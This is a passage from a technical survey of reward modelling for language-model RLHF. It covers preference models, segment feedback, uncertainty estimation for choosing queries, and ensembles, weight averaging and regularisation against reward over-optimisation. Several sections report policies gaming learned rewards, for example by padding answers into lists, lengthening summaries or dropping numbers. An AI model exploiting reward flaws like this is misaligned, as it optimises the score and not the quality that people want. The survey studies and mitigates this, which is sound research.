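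The average cross-entropy loss on held-out judgements was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement over guessing was therefore about 70% larger with regret than with partial return. People didn't follow the regret model exactly, since they gave a segment's starting position about half the weight it has in the model.

Rewards learned with the regret model had a similar but smaller advantage. With roughly 20 to 90 judgements, they led to near-optimal driving more often, and with about 180 or more, both models always did. The participants had just learned the rules, and the regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in a task they don't understand.

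Regret and partial return differ most when clips are short, because the values of the start and end states each enter the regret formula only once, while rewards add up along the whole clip. The two models make identical predictions if both clips start in the same state and run until the task is over, and chance plays no part. A one-step clip usually shows few of the consequences, so a viewer has to imagine the rest. Lengthening clips can make people's answers fit the usual partial-return formula better, and so can instructing labellers to judge only what happens inside the clip, as the 2017 team did for Atari.

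If people do answer by regret, a reward model that assumes partial return learns optimal advantages instead of rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mismatch. An action's optimal advantage is zero if it is the best choice and negative otherwise, and a clip's regret is the sum of its actions' optimal advantages with the sign reversed. A network that scores each step and adds up the scores can therefore fit such answers perfectly, but its scores then measure how good each decision was rather than how much reward it brought.

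### Whole responses, sentences and steps

In language-model training, people usually compare whole responses. Knox and colleagues count this as a segment length of one, because each response is a single action, however long it is. The reward model normally gives the whole response one score instead of adding up scores for its words, so the difference between two responses' scores need not grow with their length, as it does for clips in the idealised example. But assigning credit is still difficult, because if a long answer contains one false sentence, a preference for the other answer doesn't show which sentence was at fault.

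Smaller units include sentences and the steps of a worked solution. Fine-Grained RLHF (2023), discussed in *LEMUR*, attaches rewards to short passages and to separate categories. Feedback at this level locates mistakes more precisely, but it takes more judgements per response, and a sentence that reads well alone may contribute nothing to the answer.

A recent theoretical result bears on the same choice, although it concerns agents in general and not text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, divide an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and give the agent one piece of feedback on each. For a worked solution, the episode would be the whole solution and each segment a group of steps. When the feedback is a yes-or-no verdict whose probability depends on the segment's total reward, the reward that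 an agent must lose while learning, in the worst case, grows at least in proportion to

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\Big)\sqrt{m},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, positive or negative, for a single step. The exponential comes from the same saturation as in the idealised example. If every step in a long segment is good, the verdict is almost certainly "yes", and it reveals very little about how good the steps were.

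With 100 steps and a maximum reward of 0.1 per step, the expression equals 148 for one verdict on the whole episode, 5.2 for ten segments and 10.5 for 100. Liu and colleagues emphasise the large gain from dividing the episode, but by this formula ten segments are better than one per step. If the feedback is a noisy measurement of each segment's total reward instead of a verdict, the number of segments makes almost no difference. The loss of information therefore comes from reducing a large total to yes or no, not from adding up rewards.

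Dividing an episode more finely also gives the agent more labels, so the result doesn't show that a fixed number of judgements is better used on short segments. Each judgement also concerns a single segment rather than a comparison between two. Someone comparing two long responses of similar quality may still find the choice close, and a close choice is informative at any length.

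## Ensembles of fine-tuned language models as a guide to queries

Comparing two pieces of text can take much longer than comparing two short clips. Gleave and Irving assume five minutes per comparison of document summaries, so 100,000 comparisons would take one person about four years of full-time work. A good rule for choosing queries could therefore save far more time than it would have on Atari. In 2022 they tested whether an ensemble of fine-tuned language models could guide the choice of queries, and found no significant advantage over random choice. The likely reason, based on a follow-up experiment, is that disagreement among the members only weakly predicted where the ensemble was wrong.

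### One comparison out of sixteen

Reward models for text usually start from a language model pre-trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Gleave and Irving made each ensemble member by copying one such model, replacing its final layer with a randomly initialized layer that outputs a reward, and fine-tuning the whole network on comparisons.

The members differed in the random initialization of that final layer and in their data. Each member gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2, with equal probability, and kept the same weights for the rest of training. Each member therefore trained on about half of the comparisons, counted double, and any two members shared about a quarter of all comparisons.

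The comparisons were human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, which another team had already collected. The main model had 417 million parameters and was a small version of Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. For each query, the system drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of 92,858 and revealed the human label of just one, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Besides random choice, the study tested three rules:

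- **Uncertainty sampling** took the pair with a predicted probability closest to 50%.
- **Maximum variance** took the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most, as in the 2017 system.
- **Thompson sampling** picked one member at random and took the item to which that member gave the highest reward.

Over five random seeds, none of the three was significantly more accurate than random choice on held-out Reddit summaries. The result was the same after 1,024 labels and on a separate set of news summaries.

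Thompson sampling was an odd candidate, because labelling a summary with a high predicted reward doesn't necessarily teach the model much. Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because of noise in the judgements. Some pairs of summaries are much harder to judge than others, and this aleatoric uncertainty was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty. Maximum variance is supposed to avoid that problem, so its failure needs another explanation.

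The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Even with the full training set, about 23 times the label budget, the 417M model agreed with the human labels on only 61.8% (±3 points) of the Reddit test comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Random selection must already have achieved some of that 12-point gain, so a better selection rule had little room to improve on it.

### Does disagreement predict error?

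Gleave and Irving consider three reasons why choosing queries by variance might have failed. The ensemble's disagreement might be a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The estimate might be sound, but the acquisition rule might make poor use of it. Or the pairs in the pool might all be about equally informative, in which case no rule could do much better than random selection.

To test the quality of the estimate, they needed to know how wrong the ensemble was on each pair, and a human label doesn't reveal that. If the ensemble predicts 50% and the person picks the first summary, the true probability could have been 50% or 90%. They therefore replaced the people with an oracle, a reward model whose predicted probabilities served as the truth:

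1. They trained the oracle on the full set of human comparisons.
2. They drew new labels from its predictions for a subset of the pairs. If the oracle gave the first summary a probability of 0.7, the label favoured that summary 70% of the time.
3. They trained an ensemble on the new labels.
4. For each test pair, they measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's, and its disagreement as the variance among its members.
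5. They computed the Spearman correlation between the two, which is 1 if they rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The correlation never exceeded 0.36, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variance in the ranking of errors. The correlation rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to 0.36 with 42, and rose modestly with language model size. Bootstrap weights seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant at any of the three model sizes.

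A rough calculation shows what such a correlation is worth when choosing one pair in 16. Assume that, after rescaling, error and disagreement follow a joint normal distribution. The average position of the chosen pair, when all pairs are ranked by error, is then as follows:

| Rank correlation | Share of pairs with a smaller error than the chosen one |
|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 50% |
| 0.25 | 63% |
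| 0.36 | 68% |
| 1 | 94% |

Choosing pairs by disagreement thus shifts labels only moderately towards pairs the ensemble gets wrong. A label on such a pair is also useful only if it improves predictions on other pairs, and a single noisy label may not.

Gleave and Irving conclude that poor uncertainty estimates were largely responsible for the failure. Their case against the other two explanations is weaker. They doubt that the acquisition rule is the whole problem because choosing by variance had worked in 2017, but the 2017 results were mixed, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement when they retried the method. As for the pool, Gleave and Irving acknowledge that random choice may be a strong baseline for a task as narrow as judging summaries. They suggest finding an upper limit by greedily picking the comparisons that most improve held-out accuracy, but did not do this.

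The fixed pool may also understate the benefit of active selection. Every candidate was a pair that the earlier team had collected, and a system that could write new summaries for comparison might produce more informative pairs. The advantage of the fixed pool was that every pair already had a human label.

### Good calibration with little useful disagreement

The ensemble's overall predictions were well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. Calibration improved with larger models and more data. But good calibration doesn't show that the ensemble's uncertainty was accurate for particular pairs, because calibration is an average over many pairs and can hide large errors on each of them.

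Suppose that people prefer the first summary with probability 0.9 in half of the pairs and 0.3 in the other half. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart and predicts 0.6 for every pair is perfectly calibrated, because people prefer the first summary 60% of the time overall, but its prediction is off by 0.3 on every pair. If all the members of an ensemble make this same prediction, their disagreement is zero on every pair, so a rule that selects queries by variance can't rank the pairs.

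### Members that share their mistakes

Gleave and Irving suspect that shared pre-training makes the ensemble members too similar. All of them start from the same network, and they benefit from its knowledge of language only if fine-tuning keeps them fairly close to it. This closeness makes fine-tuning efficient, but it would also make disagreement between the members uninformative. Most earlier successes with ensembles came from networks trained from scratch, which don't have this problem.

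To see why similarity matters, we can write member $i$'s error on a pair as $s + e_i$, where all members share $s$ and $e_i$ is specific to member $i$. The variance among members depends only on the $e_i$. If $s$ is 0.2 and the individual errors are typically 0.05, the members will nearly agree while their average is off by about 0.2. Adding members averages out the $e_i$ but does not reduce $s$.

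Enlarging the ensemble to thousands of members, which Gleave and Irving suggest might be good enough, would probably raise the correlation only a little if the new members were of the same kind. With normally distributed predictions, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from $M$ members is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, or 100% for three members and 22% for 42, so most of the sampling noise had gone by the time the correlation reached 0.36. More varied members seem more likely to help. Gleave and Irving also propose training several smaller language models separately, or building uncertainty into pre-training, for example with dropout. They tested neither, and later work with separately pre-trained ensembles has mainly aimed to limit over-optimisation.

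Some indirect support for the conjecture comes from work on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small update to them. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that ensembles of reward models trained this way gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, even with different random starts. It also attributes this to a lack of diversity, and adds a training term that makes the members' updates differ more.

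Bootstrapping may matter more in other settings. In *POETS* (2026), which trains an ensemble of policies instead of reward models, random weights on the training data were a key part of keeping the members diverse. LoRA updates with more trainable parameters also consistently increased diversity. But diverse members don't necessarily disagree more where they are more likely to be wrong. For example, adding a random number to each member's score would increase the variance, but the increase would be unrelated to error.

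Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, returned to the same Reddit comparisons and got a positive result. They attribute the 2022 failure to poor uncertainty estimates and to redundant queries. Their ensemble consists of small networks on top of a frozen language model, and they choose each pair by

$$\text{information gain} + \beta \times \text{entropy of the chosen prompts}.$$

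The entropy term favors prompts unlike those already chosen. The method updates it after every choice within a batch, so after picking one post about a broken laptop, it is less likely to pick another. The method needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on Reddit and 68% fewer on news articles to train an equally good preference model.

That is a large saving, but it doesn't show that the ensemble's disagreement had become reliable, because the entropy term uses no preference labels. Redundancy is also a less convincing explanation for the 2022 result than it would be for a system that takes the top few hundred pairs from the whole pool. Gleave and Irving chose each query from 16 random candidates, which limits the number of near-duplicates selected.

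### Heads, adapters and Bayesian last layers

Since then, researchers have proposed many ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty with less compute. To be useful for choosing queries, these estimates should be higher where the model is more likely to be wrong.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods under the same conditions:

| Method | Where the spread in scores comes from |
|---|---|
| Separate heads | 20 small networks on one frozen language model |
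| LoRA adapters | 8 sets of small updates to the language model |
| Dropout | 20 random patterns of switched-off units in one fine-tuned model |
| Bayesian linear head | A distribution over the weights of one final layer |

The Bayesian head needs no ensemble. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers $z$, and the head computes the reward as $\theta^\top z$. A Laplace approximation then treats the plausible values of $\theta$ as a normal distribution around the best fit. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty about a response is

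$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, $z^+$ and $z^-$ belong to the preferred and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation. Suppose $z$ has two features and $\lambda = 1$, and that in 99 comparisons the responses differed by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. Then $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A response with $z = (1, 0)$ has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with $z = (0, 1)$ has an uncertainty of 1, because no comparison has yet tested the second feature. The estimate depends on which responses people compared and not on what they answered.

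*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies a Laplace approximation to LoRA updates. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies one to a final layer of about 512 parameters to help choose queries, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses separate heads for the same purpose. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) adds small uncertainty components to a reward model with about nine billion parameters.

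*RewardUQ* turns each uncertainty estimate into an interval around the reward and counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. It then checks how often confident predictions are right. Of the four methods, the Bayesian head did best in most settings, but separate heads did better on one of the three training datasets. The language model's size and starting point mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model, but with a generic model they did worse than adapters and dropout.

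This ranking partly reflects accuracy. The simplest version of the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, which equals 0 if confidence is unrelated to error. The published rankings use a version that also rewards accuracy, so a model that is right 80% of the time and confident about everything scores 0.40. A method can therefore rank higher by starting from a better model, even if its confidence is no better at distinguishing correct predictions from wrong ones. Calibration would not have separated the four methods, because they were about equally well calibrated in the two model sizes that *RewardUQ* examined closely. *RewardUQ* did not test any of them on choosing queries or training a policy.

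Ensembles that score single responses can also show high variance when their members agree on the preference. If one member scores two responses 3 and 2 and another scores them 13 and 12, both predict the same preference, but their scores for each response differ by 10. Gleave and Irving avoided this problem by measuring variance in the predicted preference. *RewardUQ* adds a training term that keeps scores centred on zero. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the preference directly. The model's last layer gives an uncertainty estimate that grows with distance from the training data.

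Their test comes close to query selection. They sent the most uncertain pairs to a slower and more accurate judge, the language model DeepSeek-R1, and compared this with sending the same number of random pairs. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models with 2,985 pairs, the reward model alone was 87.3% accurate and the judge alone 92.3%. Sending 24% of the pairs to the judge raised accuracy to 90.6% if they were the most uncertain and to 88.2% if they were random. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but random selection was still less accurate at equal running time, reaching 89.1% with 1,270 pairs, compared with 90.6% for the 719 uncertain pairs.

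This is good evidence that the estimate predicts error. It is weaker evidence about training, because Xu and colleagues used the judge's answer in place of the reward model's on that pair and didn't train the reward model on it. Replacing a wrong answer on one pair is easier than training the reward model to do better on other pairs.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured each method's error in predicting numerical ratings on only the half of the items about which the method was most confident. On the UltraFeedback dataset, a conventional ensemble had a mean squared error of 0.47 on its confident half, compared with 1.48 for a standard model on random halves. But the share of variation in the ratings that the predictions explained rose only from 56% to 63%. These figures imply that ratings in the confident half varied about 60% less,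 so much of the improvement came from picking items whose ratings were easy to guess. The paper's new method did better on both measures, with an error of 0.38 and 79% of the variation explained. However, its intervals cover noise in the ratings as well as missing knowledge. This makes them useful for deciding when to trust a score but can make them a poor guide for choosing queries.

How unusual the responses are may matter as much as the method. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models from different random seeds on preferences generated by a third, which supplied the true scores. The correlation between disagreement and true score was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses generated to provoke disagreement. These correlations are with quality, not error, but they suggest that disagreement is more informative about unusual text than about ordinary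 text. The Reddit pool contained summaries that people had collected for comparison, none of which were written to expose the ensemble's weaknesses.

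## Ensembles and regularisation against over-optimisation

An ensemble of fine-tuned language models is a poor guide to choosing queries because its members disagree only weakly, but it can still make the training reward more conservative. If only one of five reward models overrates a response, the other four scores can keep the combined reward down. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that this reduces over-optimisation but does not remove errors that all the members share. Regularising the policy or a single reward model addresses the same problem, usually with less computation.

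### A gold model in place of people

Detecting over-optimisation requires measuring the true quality of the policy's responses throughout training, and asking people to judge them all is expensive. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced a cheaper test in which a large "gold" reward model replaces people. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models learn from those labels. The policy then trains on a proxy, while the gold model scores the policy's responses. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy has over-optimised.

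*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used this design to test ensembles. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. For each of 46,000 instructions, the gold model labelled which of two responses was better. In some experiments the team flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble normally had five members, which trained on the same labels and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

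Coste and colleagues optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ responses from an unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest reward. It moves the output away from the original policy by a KL divergence of about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.2 nats for 64 responses and 8.4 for 12,500, the most they tried. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, changes the policy's weights in many small steps.

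### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Let $r_i$ be member $i$'s score for a response, $\bar r$ the mean of the $M$ scores and $c$ a positive constant. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores into one reward:

- **Mean:** $\bar r$
- **Minimum:** $\min_i r_i$
- **Variance penalty:** $\bar r - c \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$

Suppose five members score two responses as follows, with $c = 0.5$.

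| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 |
| Mean | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Minimum | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Variance | 1.44 | 0.02 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.88 | 1.29 |

A ranks higher under the mean because of one very high score, but B ranks higher under the other two rules. If $c$ were below 0.21, A would also rank higher under the variance penalty. The right value of $c$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so $c$ has to be halved to keep the same ranking.

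The variance penalty can also lower a response's reward when one member's score rises. If all five members give a response 2, its reward is 2. If one member's score then rises to 7, the mean rises to 3 and the variance to 4, so the reward falls to 1, which is lower than any member's score. Using the minimum score as the reward would keep it at 2.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) places cautious rules in a common framework, in which the reward model predicts a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. One way to get a cautious reward from such a distribution is to imagine an adversary who shifts probability towards low rewards but pays $\tau$ times the KL divergence for doing so. With $M$ equally weighted members, the standard solution to this problem is

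$$-\tau \ln\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\tau}\Big).$$

When $\tau$ is very large, the penalty for shifting probability outweighs the gain, and the result is the mean. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$, which is the variance penalty with $c = 1/(2\tau)$. The three rules therefore differ mainly in their degree of caution.

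### Five members against a gold model

In the best-of-$n$ tests with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. Taking the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance never led to over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. The percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, but the shape of the curves doesn't depend on that zero point.

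Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, and the gold score fell significantly. At that weight, making a response ten times as likely reduces the policy's reward by 0.46 points, compared with 0.023 points at a weight of 0.01.

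Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean reward, but only about 20% when a variance penalty was added. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards responses that some members scored too highly. Disagreement is probably more informative on these unusual responses than it was on ordinary summaries.

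Performance improved noticeably from three ensemble members to four, but little from four to five. The cautious rules also helped when the reward model was about as large as the policy, so the benefit was not limited to very weak proxies.

The gold-model design favours ensembles in one respect, because the gold model's judgement is correct by definition and the added mistakes are random. People often make systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers, which would push every ensemble member in the same direction.

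### Members with different pre-training

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human preferences and tested how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pre-trained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pre-training text. They then fine-tuned each pre-trained model five times on each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

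The 25 models performed about equally well on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When a model chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for unselected summaries. Models with the same pre-training gave those choices 2.63, and models with different pre-training gave them 2.35. The apparent gain therefore shrank to 89% of its original size when models with the same pre-training scored the choices, and to about 76% when models with different pre-training did.

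This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that shared pre-training makes ensemble members too similar. Two models with the same pre-training chose the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for two models with different pre-training.

Eisenstein and colleagues built five-member ensembles of both kinds. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter models, measured by how often a larger T5 reward model preferred the selected response to one from the original policy.

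| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pre-training, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Same pre-training, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pre-training, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pre-training, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Different pre-training helped on both tasks. The mean beat the minimum in every pairing, although Coste and colleagues had found that the minimum was safer. One likely reason is that the minimum is a noisier estimate. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the variance is 0.2 for the mean of five members and 0.45 for the minimum. The minimum also lowers every score by about the same amount unless the members disagree more about some responses than others, so it is worth the extra noise only if they disagree more about bad responses than good ones.

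That condition is more plausible with small reward models, noisy labels and a search through 12,500 responses than with a 3-billion-parameter model choosing among 64. Consistent with this, the more cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean when Eisenstein and colleagues used smaller models on Reddit summaries.

Taking the minimum can also fail because comparisons don't determine the zero point of each member's scores, which for language models can differ from prompt to prompt. If one member's scores for a prompt are ten points lower than the others', the minimum always comes from that member and the ensemble is no better than a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which keeps each pair centred near zero.

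The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their mistakes. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those preferences. PaLM 2's ratings also favoured ensembles over single models, but they showed more over-optimisation after reinforcement learning than the T5 evaluator's ratings had.

### Errors that every member shares

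Even ensembles whose members had different pre-training rewarded some undesirable behaviours. After reinforcement learning for helpful dialogue, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the individual members rewarded the same changes.

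Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well on pairs where the better option is hard to pick, but underestimate it far from the training data. In the Reddit comparisons, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. Each member of the ensemble can learn from this that longer is better and then extrapolate to summaries longer than any that people compared.

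A cautious rule can't correct such an error. With each member's error again split into a shared part $s$ and an individual part $e_i$, and with $q$ for the response's true quality, the minimum is

$$\min_i r_i = q + s + \min_i e_i,$$

so the shared error passes into the reward at full size, as it does under the other two rules. If turning an answer into a list adds 0.8 to every member's score without improving the answer, all three rules raise the reward by 0.8. The minimum protects against a fault only if at least one member doesn't have it.

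In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that this limit applies to any method that uses only the members' scores. Adding any amount to a response's assumed quality and subtracting the same amount from the shared error leaves every score unchanged. In the example, the scores are equally consistent with lists being 0.8 points better and with every member overrating them by 0.8 points. Deciding between the two requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements.

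They also show why diversity matters more than numbers. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between members is $\rho$, the variance of the ensemble's mean error is

$$v = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{M} + \frac{M-1}{M}\rho\Big).$$

If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, best-of-$n$ selection overstates the quality of the chosen response by at most $\sqrt{2v \ln n}$ on average, excluding any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. The table gives this limit for $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 64$.

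| Ensemble | Correlation | Limit on overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | – | 2.88 |
| 5 members | 0 | 1.29 |
| 5 members | 0.25 | 1.82 |
| 5 members | 0.5 | 2.23 |
| Unlimited members | 0.5 | 2.04 |

Starting from five members with a correlation of 0.5, halving the correlation lowers the limit more than adding any number of equally similar members.

Measuring shared error is difficult because the judge used as ground truth also makes mistakes. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the judge looks exactly like an error shared by every member of the ensemble. They propose using two judges with unrelated errors, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separate language model. When the ensemble's errors measured against one judge are compared with those measured against the other, the judges' noise cancels out on average. A judge that shares the ensemble's errors,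 as the T5 evaluator may have done, makes the shared error look smaller than it is.

### Shared backbones and averaged weights

An ensemble of five large reward models needs about five times the memory and computation of one. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reduced both by giving one language model three final layers, or heads, and using the lowest of their three scores. Each extra head adds only a few thousand parameters to a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They used PPO to train separate policies against this model, a single reward model and an ensemble of three complete models, then scored the policies with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy trained against the single model over-optimised, while the policies trained against the three-headed model and the ensemble reached similar gold scores.

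With only three runs per method, that evidence is encouraging but limited. Ahmed and colleagues used three members because they understood earlier work to show no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gain from the fourth. Ahmed and colleagues' full ensemble may therefore have been a weak baseline. The heads are also limited by the features they share. If the backbone gives a sound argument and a fluent but empty one the same representation, every head must give them the same score. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, which let each member adjust the language model itself, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

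Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, reduced the cost further by merging several fine-tuned reward models into one. They averaged the models' weights instead of their scores:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ contains all the weights of model $i$. The result costs no more to run than a single reward model. A policy trained on it produced better summaries than a policy trained on a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, according to an automatic judge. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised the quality and delayed the point at which it collapsed.

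WARM can average the weights of its reward models because they all start from the same pre-trained network and fine-tuning changes their weights only a little. Averaging the weights of neural networks usually ruins them, because separately trained networks can store the same knowledge in different places. WARM therefore can't combine models with different pre-training, which was the kind of diversity that helped most in the T5 experiments. Ramé and colleagues instead vary the learning rate, the dropout rate, the order of the data and the point in earlier fine-tuning from which each reward model starts. A merged model also gives only one score, so WARM can't take the minimum score across models or penalise the variance between them.

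Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging reward models' weights copes better with wrong labels than averaging their scores. In a toy network, suppose one of five models has memorised a wrong label using a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, while both weights are 0 in the other four. Averaging the scores leaves a fifth of the unit's effect. Averaging the weights makes each of them 0.2, and because the two are multiplied, only a twenty-fifth of the effect remains. A unit that all five models share keeps its full effect either way, which preserves both useful knowledge and shared errors.

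They report that averaging scores does not improve robustness to label noise, whereas in the gold-model tests ensembles helped most when labels were noisy. The two findings are compatible. Five models that have all memorised a wrong label will still get that pair wrong when their scores are averaged, but their errors on new responses may differ enough for an ensemble to help. The plain mean was also the only ensemble rule that over-optimised in the noisy best-of-$n$ tests.

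### How much the KL penalty does by itself

A KL penalty limits all movement away from the original policy, so it discourages good changes as well as bad ones. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with several penalty weights, so the penalty can be compared with an ensemble. The table gives the T5 evaluator's average score for helpful dialogue, with 220-million-parameter reward models and ensembles that use the mean of their members' rewards.

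| KL weight $\lambda$ | Single model | Same pre-training | Different pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The choice of reward model made a large difference when the penalty was weak, but hardly mattered when it was strong, because the policy then stayed close to its starting point. For a single reward model, raising the penalty weight from 0.025 to 0.1 improved the result by 1.78 points. This was slightly more than the 1.57 points gained by keeping the weight at 0.025 and switching to an ensemble whose members had different pre-training.

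The ensemble with different pre-training still scored higher than a single model with a tuned penalty. Its best score in the table is 1.75, compared with 1.43 for a single model, and it reached that score at a lower KL weight. But comparing them at only one fixed weight can greatly exaggerate the benefit. At $\lambda = 0.025$ the gap is 1.57 points, while the gap between their best scores is 0.32.

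Larger reward models also helped. A single 770-million-parameter model reached 1.83 at its best weight, slightly more than the 1.75 from an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models (1.1 billion parameters in total). A single 3-billion-parameter model reached 2.32, about the same as the ensembles of five 770-million-parameter models with different pre-training. For a similar total number of parameters, one larger model did about as well as an ensemble on this task. The evaluator was itself a large T5 model, which may have favoured the larger reward models.

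Coste and colleagues also argue for ensembles because they require only more fine-tuning of an existing pre-trained model, whereas a larger reward model requires a larger pre-trained model, which may not exist or may be too expensive to train. This argument assumes that the ensemble members share their pre-training, since members with different pre-training require several pre-training runs.

### Preserving the reward model's language ability

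Regularisation can also improve the reward model itself. Early in fine-tuning, the errors of its new, randomly initialised final layer can distort the features that the language model learned in pre-training. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original text-generating layer alongside the new reward layer and train both on the same features:

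$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{loss}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\text{loss}_{\text{text}}.$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In the simplest version, the second term trains the text layer to make the preferred response more likely, so the features must remain useful for generating text while they become useful for scoring it. Yang and colleagues call the result a generalizable reward model (GRM).

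The idea comes from a game against an adversary, in which the reward model must fit the comparisons but give little reward to the best policy that could be trained against it under a KL penalty. Solving for that policy, with some further assumptions, turns the objective into the reward loss plus text-generation losses. The practical method follows this derivation loosely, since it uses separate final layers for the reward and the text.

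Yang and colleagues compared it with a standard reward model and with the average or minimum score from three standard models. The table shows accuracy on three tests whose prompts and responses differ from the training data. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers. The HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench figures are from a 2-billion-parameter model, and the RewardBench figures are from a 7-billion-parameter model.

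| Test | Training comparisons | Standard | Ensemble of three | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH-Alignment | 400,000 | 73.4% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
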